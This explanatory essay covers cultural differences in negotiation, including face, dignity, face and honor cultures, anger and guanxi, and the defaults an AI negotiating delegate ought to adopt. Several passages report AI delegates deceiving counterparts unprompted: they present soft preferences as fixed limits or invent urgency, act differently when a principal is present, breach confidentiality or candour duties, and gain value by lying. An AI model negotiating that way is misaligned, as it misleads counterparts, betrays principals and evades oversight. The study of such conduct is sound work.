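# Cultural differences in negotiation and the default behaviour of AI negotiators

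## What an AI negotiator must decide when its instructions are silent

In a negotiation, people with conflicting interests settle how to divide something or how to work together. Companies and individuals have begun to hand part of this work to AI systems, mostly large language models (the programs behind chatbots), which can read an offer, write a reply and close a deal with no person in between. In 2022 Walmart began using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). According to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press report, AI agents now close deals at scale while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Culture matters here because negotiators learn from the people around them how a negotiator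 should behave. *Culture and Negotiation* (Brett and Crotty, 2007) defines culture as the distinct character of a social group, shown in its shared values, beliefs and norms.

Suppose that a manufacturer in Chicago needs 10,000 valves, and its purchasing manager tells an AI system only to get the lowest price from a supplier in Osaka. The system has to decide several matters the manager never mentioned, and it can't avoid deciding them, since skipping introductions, for example, is also a choice. It can name a price in its first message or begin by asking about the supplier's business. If the supplier quotes too high a price, it can answer "no", or write that the price would be difficult and let the sales manager in Osaka infer the refusal. If the manufacturer needs the valves by March, the system can mention the deadline once or stress it in every message. It can also bluff by falsely claiming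 that another supplier has offered less.

In this example, the Chicago firm is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the AI negotiates. The AI system is the delegate. The supplier is the counterpart, even if it sends its own AI system. A default constraint is a limit on conduct that the delegate observes even though the principal never stated it, such as not inventing a rival bid. A relational expectation is how a party expects to be treated, apart from the terms of the deal. For example, the sales manager in Osaka may expect the parties to get acquainted before anyone talks about money, whatever the final price.

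One might think that the instruction settles everything after all: the delegate should behave in whatever way brings the price down. But nobody knows reliably what way that is. Vaccaro and colleagues had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for AI negotiators and then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the results. Warm agents, those with instructions to be friendly and sympathetic, reached a deal more often than cold ones. When they did reach a deal, they claimed less of the value. A warm delegate is therefore likelier to come back with valves and likelier to have paid more for them, and "the lowest price" does not tell it which of these the firm minds more. (All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, so the size of the effect may have changed.)

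In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the manner of bargaining had no measurable effect on price. Agents built on Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week without checking back with them. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was not statistically significant once Anthropic's researchers controlled for that. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. This was a friendly market among colleagues with $100 each to spend, which is very different from industrial purchasing. But where manner does not affect price, an agent cannot work out how to bargain from an instruction about price alone.

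### Manner and honesty

The instructions from Chicago leave two kinds of choice open. Relational defaults concern manner, pace and care for the other side's standing, which researchers call face. Ethical defaults concern deception, threats and favours. It helps to separate them because they go wrong in different ways. A delegate that is too brusque for the sales manager in Osaka may lose her goodwill, and perhaps the order. A delegate that invents a rival bid leads her to accept terms she would have refused had she known the truth. Few people would dispute a firm's right to tell its delegate to be blunt, but its right to tell the delegate to lie is more open to dispute.

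Telling a counterpart "We need an answer by Friday" is a matter of pace if Friday is a real deadline, but a deception if it is not. Current models sometimes deceive counterparts without being instructed to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as delegates in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games. In some runs the delegate could consult a simulated principal, and in others it had only written preferences. Delegates presented a soft preference to the other side as a fixed limit in 2.9% of runs without a principal and 17.4% of runs with one. In one case, a delegate told the counterpart that a target was non-negotiable, although the principal had described it as strong but not a hard minimum and had warned against inventing a stricter limit. False urgency was much rarer, at 0.2% of runs without a principal and 0.9% with one.

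Hardly any of this conduct raised the payout. The correlation between hardening a preference and the payout was 0.08, and for false urgency and the other misconduct that Pan and colleagues tracked it was close to zero. But in *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how well they negotiate, a model that lied more than its opponent tended to take a larger share of the value. The two studies count different conduct. Most of what Pan and colleagues caught on the counterpart's side was delegates misstating where the talks stood, which may be as much confusion as deceit, whereas *PieArena* counts lies. Lie rates in the benchmark also vary widely between model families. A firm that gives no instruction about bluffing therefore gets whatever policy comes with the model it buys, and the evidence from Pan and colleagues suggests that this policy can shift with something as incidental as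 whether the purchasing manager is there to answer questions.

### Whose expectations

Even a perfectly consistent delegate would face a further difficulty, which is that two parties have views on how it should behave.

Principals disagree about how their agents should negotiate. One employee in Project Deal wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the buyers were colleagues. Another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Both said so because an interviewer had asked them. Nobody asked the purchasing manager in Chicago, who also has some idea of how the firm's representative should sound.

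For the principal's side there is at least an old body of law. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, takes five duties from the American law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and turns them into tests for AI negotiators:

- loyalty, which rules out binding the principal to terms worse than its limit
- obedience, which means taking only the steps that the principal has authorised
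- confidentiality about the principal's limit, weaknesses and private facts
- candour, which bars false factual claims on the principal's behalf
- diligence in pursuing the remedies available

Liu tested 17 models in simulated consumer disputes and sales. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 96%. The rate at which a model closes deals doesn't show whether a particular deal breached a duty, because it includes deals that betray the principal.

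The delegate owes all five duties to the principal. Candour also protects the counterpart, but Liu reports it separately and leaves it out of the main score. No similar list covers what the delegate owes the supplier in Osaka, which did not hire the delegate or write its instructions. The delegate can only learn what the supplier expects from the supplier's messages, or guess from assumptions about what people in Osaka are like.

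The two sets of expectations can conflict, for example over openness and pace. A counterpart may take frankness about needs and limits as a sign of good faith, while the principal has a right to confidentiality and good reason to insist on it. When Liu added a single sentence revealing the principal's limit to the messages of a simple rule-following agent, the agent's gains fell from 70% of what was attainable to nothing. Liu had programmed the counterpart to exploit any such disclosure fully, so this result is the worst case, not the usual one. On pace, the manager in Chicago may regard two days of introductions as wasted, and the sales manager in Osaka may regard a price demand in the opening line as rude. Whether she would is an empirical question that can't be settled from her location alone.

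### How researchers score a negotiation

To say that a default worked well or badly, one needs a measure. The commonest is points. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, a collection of disputes between people from more than 75 countries, let each party spread 100 points over the issues according to how much each one matters. A party's score is then

U = Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight the party gave to issue i, and ℓᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agreement settles that issue in its favour.

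In the valve example, the two companies negotiate price and delivery date. The Chicago buyer gives 70 points to a low price and 30 to early delivery. The Osaka supplier has a busy plant, so it gives only 30 points to a high price and 70 to late delivery.

| Agreement | Chicago | Osaka | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle price, middle date | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Low price, late delivery | 70 | 70 | 140 |
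| High price, early delivery | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Researchers call the total joint gains, the value that an agreement creates for both sides together. Splitting every difference down the middle looks fair but produces 40 fewer points than logrolling, in which each side gives way on the issue it cares less about. Logrolling works only if priorities differ: had Osaka also put 70 points on price and 30 on delivery, every possible agreement would have totalled 100, and one side could have gained only at the other's expense. Hale and colleagues measure the room for such trades as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights. The result is 0 for identical lists and 1 − 4,200/5,800, or about 0.28, for the valves. Some issues are compatible, meaning that both sides want the same thing, such as the same port of shipment, but they may still haggle over these issues because neither has noticed.

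A delegate told only to get "the lowest price" doesn't know how much the delivery date matters. To find the 140-point agreement, it must learn from its principal that a late date is tolerable and from the supplier that a late date is valuable. Whether the supplier volunteers this depends on how the conversation has gone, so courtesy and patience can affect the economic result as well as the mood.

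Mood has a measure of its own. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, call it subjective value, meaning how negotiators feel about the outcome, the process, themselves and the relationship. They began by asking 103 students, Boston residents and labour and management negotiators to list what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. Half of the respondents named nothing that concerned the objective terms. The answers fell into 20 categories, and 15 specialists then sorted examples of these into piles according to which seemed to belong together. Four groups emerged, and they became the four parts of the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire with four questions on each. For the sales manager in Osaka they would come to this:

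- feelings about the instrumental outcome: does she think she got a good deal?
- feelings about the self: did she lose face, or do something she thinks wrong?
- feelings about the process: did the other side listen, and was the procedure fair?
- feelings about the relationship: does she trust the other side, and would she deal with it again?

In a test with 104 business students, Curhan and colleagues compared these ratings with the points each student had earned. Later in the course, the students said whom they wanted as a teammate for a graded exercise. Students who had reported higher subjective value after a negotiation were keener to team up with the same person, and the points they had scored made no difference. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, then found that negotiators with higher subjective value after a first round did better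 in a second, individually and jointly, even after allowing for first-round results. If the Chicago firm will need valves again next year, it stands to gain financially from leaving the sales manager satisfied with this negotiation.

The inventory has two limitations when used to judge AI delegates abroad. The students with whom Curhan and colleagues developed and tested it all attended American universities, so it is unclear whether the four parts carry the same weight in Osaka. In large experiments, another AI system also often fills in the questionnaire. Vaccaro and colleagues compared such ratings with those of human negotiators and found a correlation of 0.54, which is high enough to compare agents roughly but makes the AI ratings a poor substitute for asking the person.

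### Comparing two cultures and pairing them

Much of what researchers know about culture and bargaining comes from studies of intracultural negotiation, in which both parties share a culture. Researchers compare how Americans bargain with Americans and how Japanese bargain with Japanese. The purchasing manager in Chicago needs to know about intercultural negotiation, in which the parties come from different cultures, and it is risky to infer how people will behave there from how they bargain with their compatriots. In *Cross-cultural Interaction*, Adler and Graham (1989) tested that inference in a simulation with 462 American, Japanese and Canadian businesspeople, and found that people behaved differently with foreigners in some important ways.

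In a later experiment that Brett and Crotty describe, Japanese negotiators dealing with each other tended to work out priorities from the pattern of offers. With Americans, they moved towards the American habit of asking and answering questions directly. Someone who had prepared for that meeting by studying how Japanese negotiators deal with each other would have expected the wrong behaviour.

Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared 47 American pairs, 18 Japanese pairs and 30 mixed pairs on the same simulated task. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either the American or the Japanese pairs. They understood less of each other's priorities, were worse at recognising an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, and made less use of the information they had about priorities. Both groups did better among themselves, so the loss came from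 the pairing rather than from a lack of skill on one side. In a study of Norwegians and Mexicans that Brett and Crotty summarise, however, the mixed pairs did about as well as the Mexican pairs and worse than the Norwegian ones, though with only six mixed pairs this is weak evidence.

An AI delegate fits neither design. It writes for a Chicago company without having been raised in that culture, and the recipient in Osaka may be a person or another company's delegate. Findings about human pairs can suggest where problems will arise, but they need to be checked against how the models behave. The developer must set the delegate's defaults before knowing who will be at either end, because the same product will buy for a Chicago company one day and sell for an Osaka company the next. Can one set of defaults serve all these parties?

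## Face in offers, refusals and disputes

Any delegate that bargains has to refuse things, and the counterpart is most likely to take offence at a refusal. Suppose the sales manager in Osaka quotes $12 a valve and the firm in Chicago wants to pay $9. The way the delegate words its refusal will affect her face, the public standing that a person claims in an encounter and can lose through others' words or acts.

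The idea of face came into English from Chinese, which has two words for it. *Lian* is moral standing, which people lose by behaving shamefully, and *mianzi* is the social standing that comes with position and recognition. The sociologist Erving Goffman made face a subject of Western research in the 1950s and 1960s. He treated ordinary conversation as a performance in which people look after their own standing and, usually, each other's.

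When the sales manager quotes $12, she also presents herself as a seller with reasonable prices. A buyer who answers "No, $12 is too high" rejects the price and casts doubt on that claim, in front of her boss if he is reading the thread. A counter-offer of $9 adds pressure, because she must now go back to the people who approved the higher figure. She would all but admit that the $12 was padded if she dropped to $9 at once, but she may lose the order if she defends the original price.

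The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the best-known account of such moments in *Politeness* (1987). They divide face into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. They call anything that puts either at risk a face-threatening act. A flat refusal mostly threatens the sales manager's positive face, since it shows that the Chicago firm thinks poorly of her offer. A demand for a lower price mostly threatens her negative face, and a counter-offer threatens both. The firm also has face at stake, because it looks weak or dishonest if its delegate declares $12 impossible on Monday and pays it on Friday.

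Brown and Levinson rank the ways of carrying out a face-threatening act from the barest to the most cautious. For the valves, they might run like this:

- plainly: "No. $12 is too high."
- with care for her wish for approval: "Your valves did best in our tests and we'd like to order them, but we can't pay $12."
- with care for her freedom to decide: "I know this is a lot to ask, but could you look at the price again?"
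- by a hint: "$12 would be difficult."
- not at all: the delegate leaves the price alone for now and asks about delivery.

Refusals further down the list are gentler but easier to miss. Softening a refusal can also lead a negotiator to invent facts or reveal confidential ones, a risk that matters more for a delegate than for a purchasing manager who knows the facts. The praise for the valves is a lie if nobody in Chicago tested them, and "our budget stops at $10" would give away the firm's limit. A delegate therefore needs ways to soften a refusal that avoid both problems.

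### Weighing a refusal

To work out how cautious a speaker should be, Brown and Levinson use a sum:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the parties, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in that culture. The greater the weight, the further down the list the speaker should go. Brown and Levinson provide no scores, so the ones below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented for illustration.

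| Who receives the refusal of $12 | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| A partner of ten years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| The same partner, now the only source of the valve | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| The same only source, where old partners do not haggle openly | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

With everything else equal, the refusal has a weight of 10 with the stranger and 6 with the old partner. The delegate could tell the partner plainly that $12 is too much, but should take more care with the stranger. This partly fits common experience, but a long relationship can also make a refusal weightier, because the firm has come to depend on the partner or because the partner thinks ten years of good service should have ended the haggling.

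A delegate can work out D from the order history and estimate P from the number of other suppliers. It has no similar record for R, which is the source of much of the cultural difference. Adding up the factors also loses information. The new supplier at 10 and the indispensable partner at 11 call for about the same amount of caution, but probably not the same kind. Stiff formality is normal with a new supplier, but an old partner may take it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

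Two Japanese linguists raised a more basic objection. One of them, Yoshiko Matsumoto, argued in 1988 that the concept of negative face assumes a Western kind of self, an individual mainly concerned with keeping others off his or her territory. When Japanese people introduce themselves, they commonly add *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, roughly "please treat me well". Brown and Levinson's account treats this as a request and therefore an imposition, but in Japan it is good manners because the speaker acknowledges depending on the other person.

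Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that much Japanese politeness is *wakimae*, or discernment, rather than strategy. *Wakimae* means knowing one's place in a situation and speaking accordingly. Speakers have to choose verb forms that suit their relationship with the listener even to remark that today is Saturday, which threatens nobody's face.

The objection defeats the claim that people everywhere chiefly want to be left alone, and the claim that politeness is always compensation for a threat. It leaves standing the observation that refusals cost the hearer something, and that distance and power affect how people word them. For a delegate writing in Japanese, the practical consequence is an order of work. It must settle the level of formality from the relationship first, for every message, and only then decide how much to soften this particular refusal. (Korean verb endings also mark the relationship,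 so an AI agent that negotiates in Korean makes a choice about politeness that English would let it avoid.)

### Concern for face and competitive bargaining

The communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey began developing face-negotiation theory in 1985 to explain how cultures differ in handling conflict, and by 2005 it had seven assumptions and 24 propositions. The theory assumes that people in every culture do facework, meaning that they act to protect, repair or attack someone's standing. In a conflict, people in individualist cultures mainly defend their own face and tend to argue for their position, whereas people in collectivist cultures give more weight to the other person's face and to the relationship, so they more often avoid the subject, give way or bring in a third party.

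The timing of facework also differs between cultures. Preventive facework, such as hedges, disclaimers and apologies in advance, comes before a threat to face, and Ting-Toomey expects more of it in collectivist cultures. Restorative facework, such as excuses, jokes and counter-attacks, comes afterwards. By this reasoning, the purchasing manager in Chicago would hear a "no" and defend his figure, while the sales manager in Osaka would have arranged matters so that nobody had to say "no". Ting-Toomey also allows for differences within a culture, depending on how separate individuals see themselves from others.

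Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Dignity, face, and honor cultures* that researchers keep finding highly competitive negotiations in East Asia, although the discussion so far might suggest that negotiators there are accommodating. To explain this, they used a classification that Angela Leung and Dov Cohen proposed in 2011, which sorts cultures by where people get their sense of worth.

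In dignity cultures, such as the United States, people base their worth on meeting their own standards and goals, and others can't easily take it away. The law restrains self-interest more than neighbours' scrutiny does. In face cultures, such as China, a person's worth depends on whether others think they fulfil the duties of their fairly fixed place in a hierarchy. In honor cultures, such as Qatar, people must claim their worth, get others to acknowledge it and defend it. Their standing is less settled than in face cultures, so they have a reason to look strong.

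These types should matter most when someone gives offence. Hale and colleagues expect people in a dignity culture to shrug off a breach of norms and people in an honor culture to respond with open anger. They expect people in a face culture to stop showing emotion, because retaliating would further lower the offended person's standing. A delegate could easily mistake this lack of visible emotion for consent.

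*A Measurement Model for Dignity, Face, and Honor Cultural Norms* (Yao, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2017) turned the classification into a questionnaire about norms. The researchers checked that the answers fell into three factors, then gave the questionnaire to people from 26 cultures. The scores distinguished the three regions that Leung and Cohen had in mind, and separated face from honor cultures, which older schemes treat alike. The scores also accounted for cultural differences in norms about negotiating tactics.

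Other data fit the three types less neatly. Participants in Hale and colleagues' dispute corpus, KODIS, also rated statements about their own culture, such as "People must always be ready to defend their honor". Those who gave higher dignity ratings tended to give slightly higher face ratings too (a correlation of 0.17), so the two are not opposites. When the researchers grouped countries by their scores, they got five clusters rather than three. Sweden had its own cluster, and Mexico shared one with Poland, Greece and Turkey. Researchers also disagree about whether a single label can describe a whole country.

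Aslani and colleagues compared one country of each type. Social science and humanities undergraduates at prestigious universities in the United States, China and Qatar negotiated a new business relationship face to face with someone from their own country. The Chinese and Qatari students relied more on competitive tactics than the Americans. They also shared less information, created less total value and divided it less equally, according to *International business negotiation*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG by two of the researchers, Jimena Ramirez-Marin and Jingjing Yao. Chicago and Osaka would miss their 140-point agreement in the same way if both kept their priorities secret.

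People in face and honor cultures care a great deal about their standing, and Ramirez-Marin argues that they bargain hard because their own worth is at stake along with the price. Yao adds that two parties who have just met must also establish who ranks higher, so an agreement in which both win may not look like a success to either. He says that harmony is for friends and family. In dignity cultures, the parties start by assuming they are equals, which makes it less risky to be open.

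Another comparison supports the honor part of this. Semnani-Azad (2012), in *Being Tough Doesn't Always Pay Off*, reports that Iranian negotiators were more competitive than Canadian ones, expressed more emotion and achieved lower joint gains. However, students in one country are thin evidence for a whole type of culture, and none of these negotiators faced a foreigner. Negotiators from a face culture also don't necessarily waste value. In Brett and Okumura's study, Japanese pairs did better than pairs of one Japanese and one American negotiator.

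These findings contradict the assumption that someone who takes care over wording will also give way on terms, but not Brown and Levinson's account, which describes how people word things. The sales manager in Osaka may write courteously, expect courtesy in return and still hold out for $12.

### Anger as a bargaining tactic

In February 1994 President Bill Clinton was unusually blunt in pressing the Japanese prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, to open Japan's markets to American cars and other goods. Hosokawa asked him to give up the threats and anger, but Clinton kept the same tone, and the talks ended without agreement. One summit can't show that the anger was to blame. Experiments in the 2000s generally found that negotiators who expressed anger won larger concessions, because they seemed tough and close to walking away, but nearly all the participants were Western.

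Hale and colleagues cite three experiments as evidence that the effect of anger depends on culture. Psychologists at INSEAD, a business school in France, and the University of California, Berkeley, published them in 2010. All the participants were students at a large university in the western United States, and were either European American or of East Asian descent. Most of the students of East Asian descent came from Asian countries, including China, Vietnam and South Korea, and some came from the United States.

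In the first experiment, 130 students imagined selling technical equipment to a client who insisted on a warranty. They all read the same dialogue, except that half of them saw the client described as speaking angrily, with exclamation marks added. European Americans said they were more likely to grant the warranty when the client was angry, while Asians and Asian Americans said they were less likely to. Both groups judged the client equally angry, so they differed in how they reacted to the anger.

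Another 155 students then bargained over the price, warranty and service contract of mobile phones, with the chance of a cash prize that depended on their points. They believed the buyer was another student, but it was a computer that made the same offers to everyone. Some also received messages such as "This offer makes me really angry". European Americans conceded more to the angry buyer than to the neutral one, and Asians and Asian Americans conceded less. The effect was not large, as the combination of culture and anger accounted for about 8% of the variation in concessions that other factors had left unexplained.

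In the last experiment, with 182 students, the researchers tried to change the reaction. They told some participants that most people express anger in negotiations and that it was acceptable in this study. Asian and Asian American participants then conceded as much to an angry buyer as European Americans usually did. When European Americans were told that anger was unacceptable, they became as unyielding as the Asian participants. Because either instruction removed the cultural difference, the results suggest that participants were following a belief about what is proper in the situation. A delegate cannot infer that belief from a name or an address.

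All three experiments dealt with claiming value, and the participants didn't know where the angry party came from. The experiments also don't show how people in honor cultures respond to anger. In an earlier study, Moroccans, like Westerners, made larger concessions to angry negotiators. That fits poorly with the idea that anger provokes retaliation wherever a person's worth depends on the judgment of others.

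### Reasons, and talk of trust

The standard American advice is to soften a refusal by explaining it. *Getting to Yes*, the best-known handbook on negotiation, tells readers to separate the people from the problem and to argue from objective standards. *Culture and getting to yes* (Gelfand, Severance and colleagues, 2015) examined whether this kind of talk is associated with good agreements outside the West.

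In the study, 38 pairs of members of the public in the United States and 30 in Egypt each had an hour to negotiate. One person represented a developer planning a shopping mall, and the other represented a large retailer that wanted the right to sublet its space in case business turned bad. The developer feared losing control over which shops moved in. A simple yes or no on subletting would satisfy only one side, but the pair could devise a better agreement, such as letting the retailer sublet up to 30% of the space if it proved financial hardship. Coders who didn't know which country an agreement came from rated how well it served both sides, from 1 to 7. The American agreements averaged 4.20 and the Egyptian ones 2.40.

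Gelfand and colleagues then counted certain kinds of words in 35 American and 29 Egyptian conversations and correlated the counts with the ratings.

| Kind of word | Agreement serves both sides: USA | Egypt | One side dominates: USA | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ("because", "reason", "solution") | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
| Moral integrity ("honest", "trust", "commit") | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
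| Protecting honor ("reputation", "protect", "strong") | −0.27 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.38 |

Pairs who used more words associated with reasoning reached better agreements if they were American but worse ones if they were Egyptian. Gelfand and colleagues suggest that in an honor culture, arguing only from facts can seem cold, and that people who never mention honesty or loyalty give a stranger no reason to trust them.

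These results are tentative because the samples are small and the Egyptian correlations for moral integrity fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also counted words in English translations of the Egyptian conversations. The correlations don't show which way the effect runs, since being stuck may make a pair argue more. Within Egypt, pairs of men averaged 3.75 and pairs of women 1.13, a wider gap than the one between the countries. A delegate that adapted to the Egyptian average would therefore be using a figure that describes neither group.

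### When the parties are already in dispute

A sales manager who quotes a price to a new customer can walk away without losing face. That is harder once the valves have arrived, some of them leak, and the customer in Chicago has complained to the whole industry. A dispute concerns a relationship that has already gone wrong, and each side has usually made the other look bad before they start talking.

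KODIS covers a dispute between a buyer and a seller, with 4,061 participants from over 75 countries. The buyer has paid $75 for a basketball jersey with Kobe Bryant's name, as a present for a terminally ill nephew, and receives another player's. The seller insists that the website never promised a particular player. They have posted insulting reviews of each other, and they argue by text chat over a refund, the two reviews and an apology. An apology costs no money and withdrawing a review costs little, but participants could show how much face mattered to them by assigning some of their 100 points to either.

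About 18% of these disputes ended with someone walking out, even though that cost the participants part of their bonus, compared with 3.5% in CaSiNo, a comparable collection of negotiations over deals. Hale and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to score the emotion in each message, then compared failed disputes with those that ended in agreement. Buyers usually came in angrier than sellers. In failed disputes, the seller answered anger with anger and the buyer grew angrier still. In disputes that ended in agreement, the seller didn't return the anger and the buyer calmed down. This doesn't prove that the sellers' restraint made the difference, because sellers may have found it easier to stay calm with reasonable buyers.

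Expressed emotion also helps predict how people feel after a dispute. In a sample of 406 disputes, it accounted for nearly half of the variation in participants' feelings about the process and the other person, even though the analysis left out what they had argued or agreed. But the relation differs between countries. Hale and colleagues fitted a statistical model to disputes between Americans and used it to predict satisfaction in other disputes. It explained 24% of the variation among other American pairs, 21% among Canadians, 19% among Britons, 14% among Mexicans and only 5% among South Africans.

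Either the same emotions have different effects in South Africa or GPT-4o misreads South African anger, and the researchers think both are probably true. Either way, a delegate that judges the mood of a conversation by American standards will be least reliable with the people who differ most from Americans. KODIS can't show how it would perform in Osaka, because no East Asian country contributed ten or more participants to the pairs of human disputants.

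### A default refusal for the delegate

Suppose the manager in Chicago has said the valves can come late. The delegate could write: "Thank you for the quotation. We can't accept $12 a valve. Would a later delivery date make $9 possible?" The refusal is clear, but it doesn't criticise the price or the person who set it. The question lets the sales manager lower the price in exchange for more time, without admitting that $12 was too much. It also brings up delivery, which a competitive counterpart might never have mentioned.

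Brown and Levinson's sum is somewhat useful for adjusting this message. The delegate can be more formal with strangers and with suppliers the firm depends on, and relax when the counterpart does. Since it can't measure R, it should probably err towards formality. A slightly stiff message to an old partner seems easier to put right than a rude one to a stranger, although none of these studies tested this with an AI system as the sender.

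The results from China and Qatar are a reason to treat courtesy and concessions separately. A delegate that lowers its demands to spare the other side's face makes an unnecessary concession, because better wording would have had the same effect. It should also not read a polite reply as a sign that the counterpart is about to give in. Showing respect may also lead to better terms. Ramirez-Marin cites research in which negotiators from honor cultures were more generous than those from dignity cultures as long as they did not feel threatened.

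The delegate should not express anger by default. Anger drew larger concessions from European Americans, but it risks reducing concessions from others, and the delegate can't know in advance how a counterpart will respond. Saying "this offer makes us angry" is also false if nobody on the principal's side is angry. A principal who wants the delegate to use this tactic can ask for it.

It is harder to decide how much the delegate should explain, because the American and Egyptian results point in opposite directions. As a compromise, the delegate can give one short, true reason, and more if the counterpart asks. Adding a true statement of commitment, such as "we will pay on the day we agree", seems safer, because such language was associated with better agreements in Egypt and made no difference in the United States. The default should leave out talk of strength and reputation, which was associated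 with one-sided deals among the Americans.

In a dispute, the delegate should ignore insults and reply only to the issue. If the sales manager writes that Chicago is lying about the leaks, the delegate can answer that 40 of the valves failed inspection and offer to send the inspection report, provided that this is true and the firm is willing to share both the figure and the report. An apology may be worth more to her than part of the refund. But apologising can also amount to admitting fault on the firm's behalf, so the delegate should ask the manager in Chicago first.

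## Building a relationship before discussing terms

A buyer can refuse a $12 price politely and still offend by raising price too early. Sikorski and Albrecht (2025) reviewed 48 studies in *Trust in the Context of Intercultural Negotiations* and report that people in Arabic-speaking countries and Latin America usually do not discuss terms until they trust each other to some degree. Building that trust takes time, possibly more when more money is at stake. During two days of tours and dinners that seem wasted to a purchasing manager from Chicago, his hosts may be deciding whether to negotiate with him at all. Ramirez-Marin and Brett (2011) argue in *Relational Construal in Negotiation* that in certain cultures the relationship is itself the reason for negotiating.

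### What the early stage is for

A contract protects a buyer only if a court will enforce it at a cost the buyer can afford. Where people doubt that, they need to find out beforehand whether the other side keeps its word, and they want it to have reasons to. For *Searching for trustworthiness*, Brett and Mitchell (2020) interviewed 82 managers from 33 national cultures about how they judge a new business partner. The managers checked the company's record, asked people they knew for an introduction, socialized with the partner, and tested the partner by watching its reactions.

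A visit can reveal things that documents don't. In *How to Build Strong Business Relationships — Remotely*, Brett and Mitchell (2022) quote a manager in Thailand whose company put off a decision until the two sides could meet during a break in the pandemic. At the meeting, she learned that one man made all of the other company's decisions, and the deal did not go ahead.

The valve negotiation shows why this can be worth the time. Chicago and Osaka get 50 points each by splitting every difference and 70 each by trading a low price for late delivery, but somebody has to reveal their priorities first. Suppose the Chicago firm admits that it can wait. An honest supplier offers the trade. A supplier that exploits the admission takes the late date and holds out for the high price as well, which gives Osaka 100 points and Chicago none. (Chicago could still walk away, so this is the worst case.)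 If p is the probability that the supplier is honest, speaking up pays on average when

70p > 50, that is, when p > 0.71.

A buyer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the supplier is honest will keep quiet, and both sides will miss the better agreement. Checking the supplier's record and testing the supplier give the buyer a better estimate of that chance.

The early stage can also change how the supplier behaves. Assume that an honest supplier earns 70 points on this order and on every later one. A supplier that cheats earns 100 now but only 50 on each later order, because the buyer no longer volunteers information. If d is the chance, after each order, that another will follow, honesty pays when

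70/(1 − d) > 100 + 50d/(1 − d), that is, when d > 0.6.

Exchanging favours raises d, since a party that is owed something has a reason to come back. An introduction adds a penalty for cheating. If cheating also lost the supplier 40 points' worth of business with the person who introduced the two companies, the supplier would earn 60 by cheating and 70 by being honest, even if it expected no more orders from Chicago.

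### Guanxi

The best-known example is the Chinese concept of *guanxi* (literally "relations"), a tie between two people that entitles each to ask the other for help and obliges the other to give it if possible. It usually starts from something they share, such as a family, a home town, a school or a former employer. Two people who share none of these look for an intermediary who has *guanxi* with both.

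Suppose the Chicago firm also approaches a valve maker in Wenzhou. The owner has never heard of it, but the firm's chief engineer went to university with a woman who now buys from him, and she introduces them over dinner. In doing so, she vouches for the Americans, and she will lose face with the owner if they don't pay their bills. Some months later, the owner rushes out a small order at no extra charge. The firm now owes him *renqing*, a favour that it should return, though not at once and not necessarily in the same form. If it paid him the exact cost of the rush the next morning, he might think it wanted to end both the obligation and the relationship.

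In 1987 the psychologist Kwang-kuo Hwang placed guanxi ties between family ties and purely practical ones, such as a passenger's tie to a taxi driver. Family members give what a relative needs, while a passenger and driver expect a fair exchange on the spot and nothing afterwards. People in a guanxi tie keep a loose account of what they have given each other and leave it open for years.

Guanxi is a tie of obligation, which is different from liking someone. Warm feeling, or *ganqing*, strengthens the tie, but the owner may be unable to refuse the engineer's classmate even if he finds her tiresome. He may also greatly enjoy an evening with a stranger from Chicago without owing him anything.

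Such a relationship is also more binding than ordinary networking. An American manager who collects business cards at a trade fair can ask those contacts for help, but they have no obligation to reply. In a 2009 study of Chinese and American managers' professional networks, Roy Chua, Michael Morris and Paul Ingram distinguished trust based on affection from trust in someone's reliability. The two kinds of trust were more closely linked among the Chinese managers. Economic dealings built affection-based trust more among the Chinese than among the Americans, while friendship had a stronger effect among the Americans. Sharing many acquaintances with a contact raised trust in that contact's reliability only among the Chinese, as one would expect if acquaintances act as guarantors.

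Katherine Xin and Jone Pearce argued in 1996 that Chinese managers used guanxi in place of legal protection. They found that executives of private companies, which the law protected least, relied on connections more than executives of state-owned companies did. If guanxi only substitutes for legal protection, it should fade as courts improve. The sociologist Doug Guthrie concluded in 1998, from interviews in Shanghai, that its importance was declining. The anthropologist Mayfair Yang replied in 2002 that it was disappearing from some areas, such as the hunt for scarce consumer goods, but spreading in others, such as dealings between businesses and officials. If Yang is right, the Chicago firm should expect to need the introduction in Wenzhou even if a court would enforce its contract.

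### From trust to joint gains

The usual economic argument for building a relationship is that people who trust each other share information, which lets them find better agreements. *Paying a price* (Gunia, Brett and colleagues, 2010) tested this in three studies with Indian and American business students and managers.

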